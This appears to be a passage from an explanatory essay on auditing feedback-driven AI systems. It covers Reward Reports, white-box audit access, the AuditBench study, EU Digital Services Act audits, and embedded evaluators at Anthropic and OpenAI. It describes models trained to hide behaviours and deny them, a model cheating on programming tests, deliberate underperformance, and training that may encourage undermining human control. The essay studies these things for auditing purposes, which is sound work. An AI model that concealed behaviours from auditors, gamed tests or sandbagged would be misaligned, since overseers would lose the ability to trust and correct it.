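People inside a company usually know why it changed its feed and what it trained the previous version on, but an auditor can't learn this from better statistics. Researchers and regulators have therefore proposed that developers keep a running record of what their systems optimise for, that auditors look inside the systems, and that someone keeps measuring them for as long as they run.

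### Reward Reports

Many developers write model cards, short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs. Gilbert and colleagues argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that issuing a new card with every update would not be enough for a system that learns from its use. Each card covers one version, but harm may come from a series of updates, for example when one update undoes what an earlier one did for a vulnerable group. Cards also leave out why the designers chose to have the system learn, what they expected of it and what evidence would prove them wrong. A model can also change while its interface stays the same, so users may not notice that the old card no longer applies.

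A Reward Report is a document that the developer writes before release and then keeps revising. It has six parts:

| Part | What the developer records | Possible entry for the invented feed |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when each reward was in force | Clicks, since launch |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, and those the developer monitors but doesn't reward | Clicks are the reward; the company also monitors ratings |
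| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system, and how they can contest its decisions | Users and writers; a complaints form |
| Implementation | How the developer measures the reward, and how often it retrains the system on what data | Monthly retraining on clicks, including clicks on trial posts |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far to trust them | A yearly survey of ratings |
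| System maintenance | When the next revision is due, what would force an earlier one, and a changelog | "The feed now estimates click rates for each user separately" |

The last part matters most for a feedback-driven system. Its update triggers are events that require the developer to reopen the report, such as a metric leaving its safe range or a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. The changelog records the date of each update, the reason for it and what the developer has learned since. Gilbert and colleagues regard it as the main difference between Reward Reports and other documentation.

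A badly chosen trigger may never go off. Suppose the company that runs the invented feed promises to review it if the average rating falls below 3.9. The update that gives the small group nothing but angry posts lowers the average from 4 to 3.96, so there is no review. The same update would have triggered one if the company had promised a review when the average rating from the least satisfied 2% of users fell below 3.

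The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, the Meta chatbot that let users flag bad replies. Gilbert and colleagues worked with its designers to build a report from the model cards and other material Meta had published. The report brings together questions that the cards alone do not: whether Meta judges the chatbot by the length of its conversations or by the ratio of positive to negative feedback, how often it will retrain the language model, what outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its release. Another example covers MovieLens, a film recommender running since 1997. Its changelog lists real updates and what prompted them, such as new interfaces and a growing number of users.

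The developer writes the report and can leave out whatever is embarrassing, but a dated written claim at least gives an auditor something to check. In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues wanted the reports to let third parties audit the design choices and litigants contest them in court.

Even when a trigger is written down, a company and an outsider can disagree about whether it has been reached. A recent example involves a different kind of developer-written document, the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes on its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, checked one section of a report against a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but considers it plausible that the models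 had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

A second objection is that a reward doesn't determine what a system learns to do. The invented feed's reward entry would read "clicks" both before and after the update that harmed the small group. Still, a truthful entry would have shown whether the feed maximised clicks or ratings, which an auditor could not have determined from its behaviour before the update. The auditor would also have known from the changelog that it was time to repeat the test, but could not have predicted the result from either record.

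It is also far from certain that companies would keep such reports. Gilbert and colleagues prepared all four of the paper's examples themselves, and the one on traffic control is hypothetical. The examples show that the format can be filled in, but not that a platform would record its own changes while under commercial and political pressure. The academics studying Facebook in 2020 would have learned about the 63 emergency changes to its feed from a changelog only if Facebook had filled it in and let them read it.

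### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to more than a system's inputs and outputs. The results of a black-box audit depend on which queries the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output, and use them to direct a search for failures. An auditor of the invented feed could look for the changes to a user's history that would most increase the score of an angry post, and would probably find a history full of clicks on angry posts without having to think of it first. Casper and colleagues also recommend training the model further and studying its internal activity. Records of the training data and of the company's own tests can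 also help auditors decide where to look.

Companies object that deeper access would expose their secrets. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. To limit leaks, they suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room. Contracts and legal duties, which already bind auditors in other industries, would add protection.

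Cen and Alur make the best case for testing from outside. Black-box methods work whatever is inside the system, so an auditor can run the same test after a company replaces one type of model with another. This helps when a system keeps changing, because an analysis of particular internal signals may have to start again after each update. But Cen and Alur regard black-box access only as a minimum, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that rigorous audits need more. The disagreement is largely about how much the extra access improves results in practice.

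### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this for language models. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Some copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

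The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, with or without extra tools, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any guess to be right. Each combination of model and tools was tested in 16 runs.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool gives the model raw text to continue outside the format of a conversation, which may bring out things the model has learned not to reveal as an assistant. A second language model writes many such openings and collects the results. Without this help, the investigator had to write the openings itself, and it left the tool unused in two-thirds of runs and did no better than with chat.

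Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 points. A tool meant to steer the model towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then output false confessions, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

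This is good evidence that deeper access doesn't automatically produce a better audit. It is weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues, because the experiment didn't test gradient-based searches, further training by the auditor, or access to the company's records, all of which they recommend. The investigator also failed to use some of what the tools found. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool picked out signals about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

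The winning tool also needs more access than the term "black-box" suggests. An outsider using a chatbot through its public app can't normally make it continue raw text outside a conversation, so even this form of access may require the company's cooperation.

The results may not carry over to objectives a system has learned from its users. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that learned from documents. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on models that learned from demonstrations. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings is more like the second group, because nobody gives it documents describing what it will become.

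One of the planted behaviours, praising only Anthropic researchers, resembles the targeting of a small group. Chatting with the model usually failed to reveal it, and none of the tools for reading internals helped. The investigator succeeded by making the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how it treated them. This exposed the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs when the model had the weaker training against confession.

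The same method should be much harder to use on the chatbot that learned to target 2% of its users. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours through conversations, half of the training conversations demonstrated the behaviour. If the users a model invents resemble the users in its training data, an auditor of this chatbot would need about 149 invented users for a 95% chance of including at least one gameable user, and would then have to notice what set that user apart.

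Each planted behaviour can also be described in a sentence, so a judge can tell whether a guess is right. The objective of a feed that gives ratings a weight of 0.05 against clicks can't be described so simply, and ten different guesses could all be partly right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Their models also stayed fixed, whereas a feedback-driven system might change between the first run and the sixteenth.

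### Yearly audits and data access in the European Union

The access discussed so far depends on a company's consent. The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, makes some of it compulsory for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors get access to all relevant data and to the company's premises, and no firm can audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the company has a month to set out how it will respond to the recommendations. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

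These audits fix two weaknesses of outside testing, because the company can't refuse to cooperate and the audit is repeated every year. But they test whether the company complies with the law, not what its feed optimises for. The Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems. The invented feed's company could truthfully say that it shows people posts they are likely to click, and an auditor could confirm it. Whether anyone discovered the small group would probably depend on whether the company's own yearly risk assessment had looked for it. The year between audits is also long enough for a company that updates its feed every two weeks to go through about 26 versions.

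Under Article 40, researchers can ask a platform directly for data that are already public on its service. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access. For data that aren't public, researchers apply to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. They have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures taken against them. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

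The detailed rules for this second route took effect on 29 October 2025. Their examples of data that researchers might request include records of what individual users saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of its service to randomly chosen users. Such tests could compare real people under different policies, which sock puppets and donated histories do not. They could also provide the histories under several recommenders that Carroll and colleagues need to estimate whether a feed changes its users' tastes. But the law doesn't help a researcher whose question falls outside systemic risk, and a company can only hand over the results of tests it has run.

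### What published ranking code reveals

X has published much of its ranking code, which is more than the law requires. For some questions, published code is better evidence than any amount of observation. Watching all 100 users of the invented feed could only narrow λ, the weight on ratings in its scoring formula, to a range. The company could remove that ambiguity by publishing λ.

But the formula uses predictions from a trained model. Someone who reads that the feed ranks posts by predicted clicks still can't tell that 2 users in 100 see only angry posts, because that fact comes from the users' data and isn't in the code. Retraining can also change the feed completely without any change to the published code.

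Successive code releases serve as a rough changelog. They show, for example, that X has cut its multiplier for replies, but not why. To check that the company uses the published multiplier, an auditor would need the predictions for particular posts. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like, another has 1% and 40%, and the multiplier for likes stays at 0.5. With the old reply multiplier of 13.5, the first post scores 0.37 and ranks above the second, which scores 0.335. With the new one of 5, the first scores 0.20 and ranks below the second, which scores 0.25. An auditor could soon tell which multiplier was in use from a log of predictions and rankings, but not from the code alone.

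### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 two leading AI companies began letting outside assessors into their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access is needed because tests of the final version shortly before release come too late for some of the most serious risks, which can arise while a company is still using the model internally. Such tests also don't examine the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

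Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that the company can't release all the information relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

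Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this one, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The assessment states its main conclusions about risk freely, but reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say this and to list the kinds of evidence that were missing. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the omitted material and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable result. But nobody else can recheck the figures as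 Barenstein rechecked ProPublica's.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The terms are narrower and differ between them, as the company's announcement and those of two assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, make clear:

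| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
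| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to inferring an objective because it includes training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. With these, an assessor can examine what the training signal rewarded instead of reconstructing it from behaviour. METR can compare successive versions from the same training run, which outsiders can almost never do.

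Critics mainly complain that the assessors lack the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors have very narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that talking to employees matters because they can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

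Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The post also quotes a rule that Apollo may publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions. Transluce may similarly disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rights make it harder to mistake a restricted audit for a complete one, though they don't supply the missing evidence.

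Timing is also a problem when a system keeps changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. That is reasonable when a flaw is dangerous, but by the time the public reads the finding, OpenAI may have already replaced the model. A six-week pilot also can't follow a chatbot through a year of updates.

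OpenAI's first assessments also concentrate on training and internal use. An assessor could complete one without examining how a chatbot treats the few users who reward bad advice. To find those users, an auditor would need regular access to conversations and to what the chatbot remembers about each person, and permission to run tests after every update. The auditor could then apply the betting tests directly to the company's logs.

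For now, the companies decide which evaluators get access and on what terms. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.
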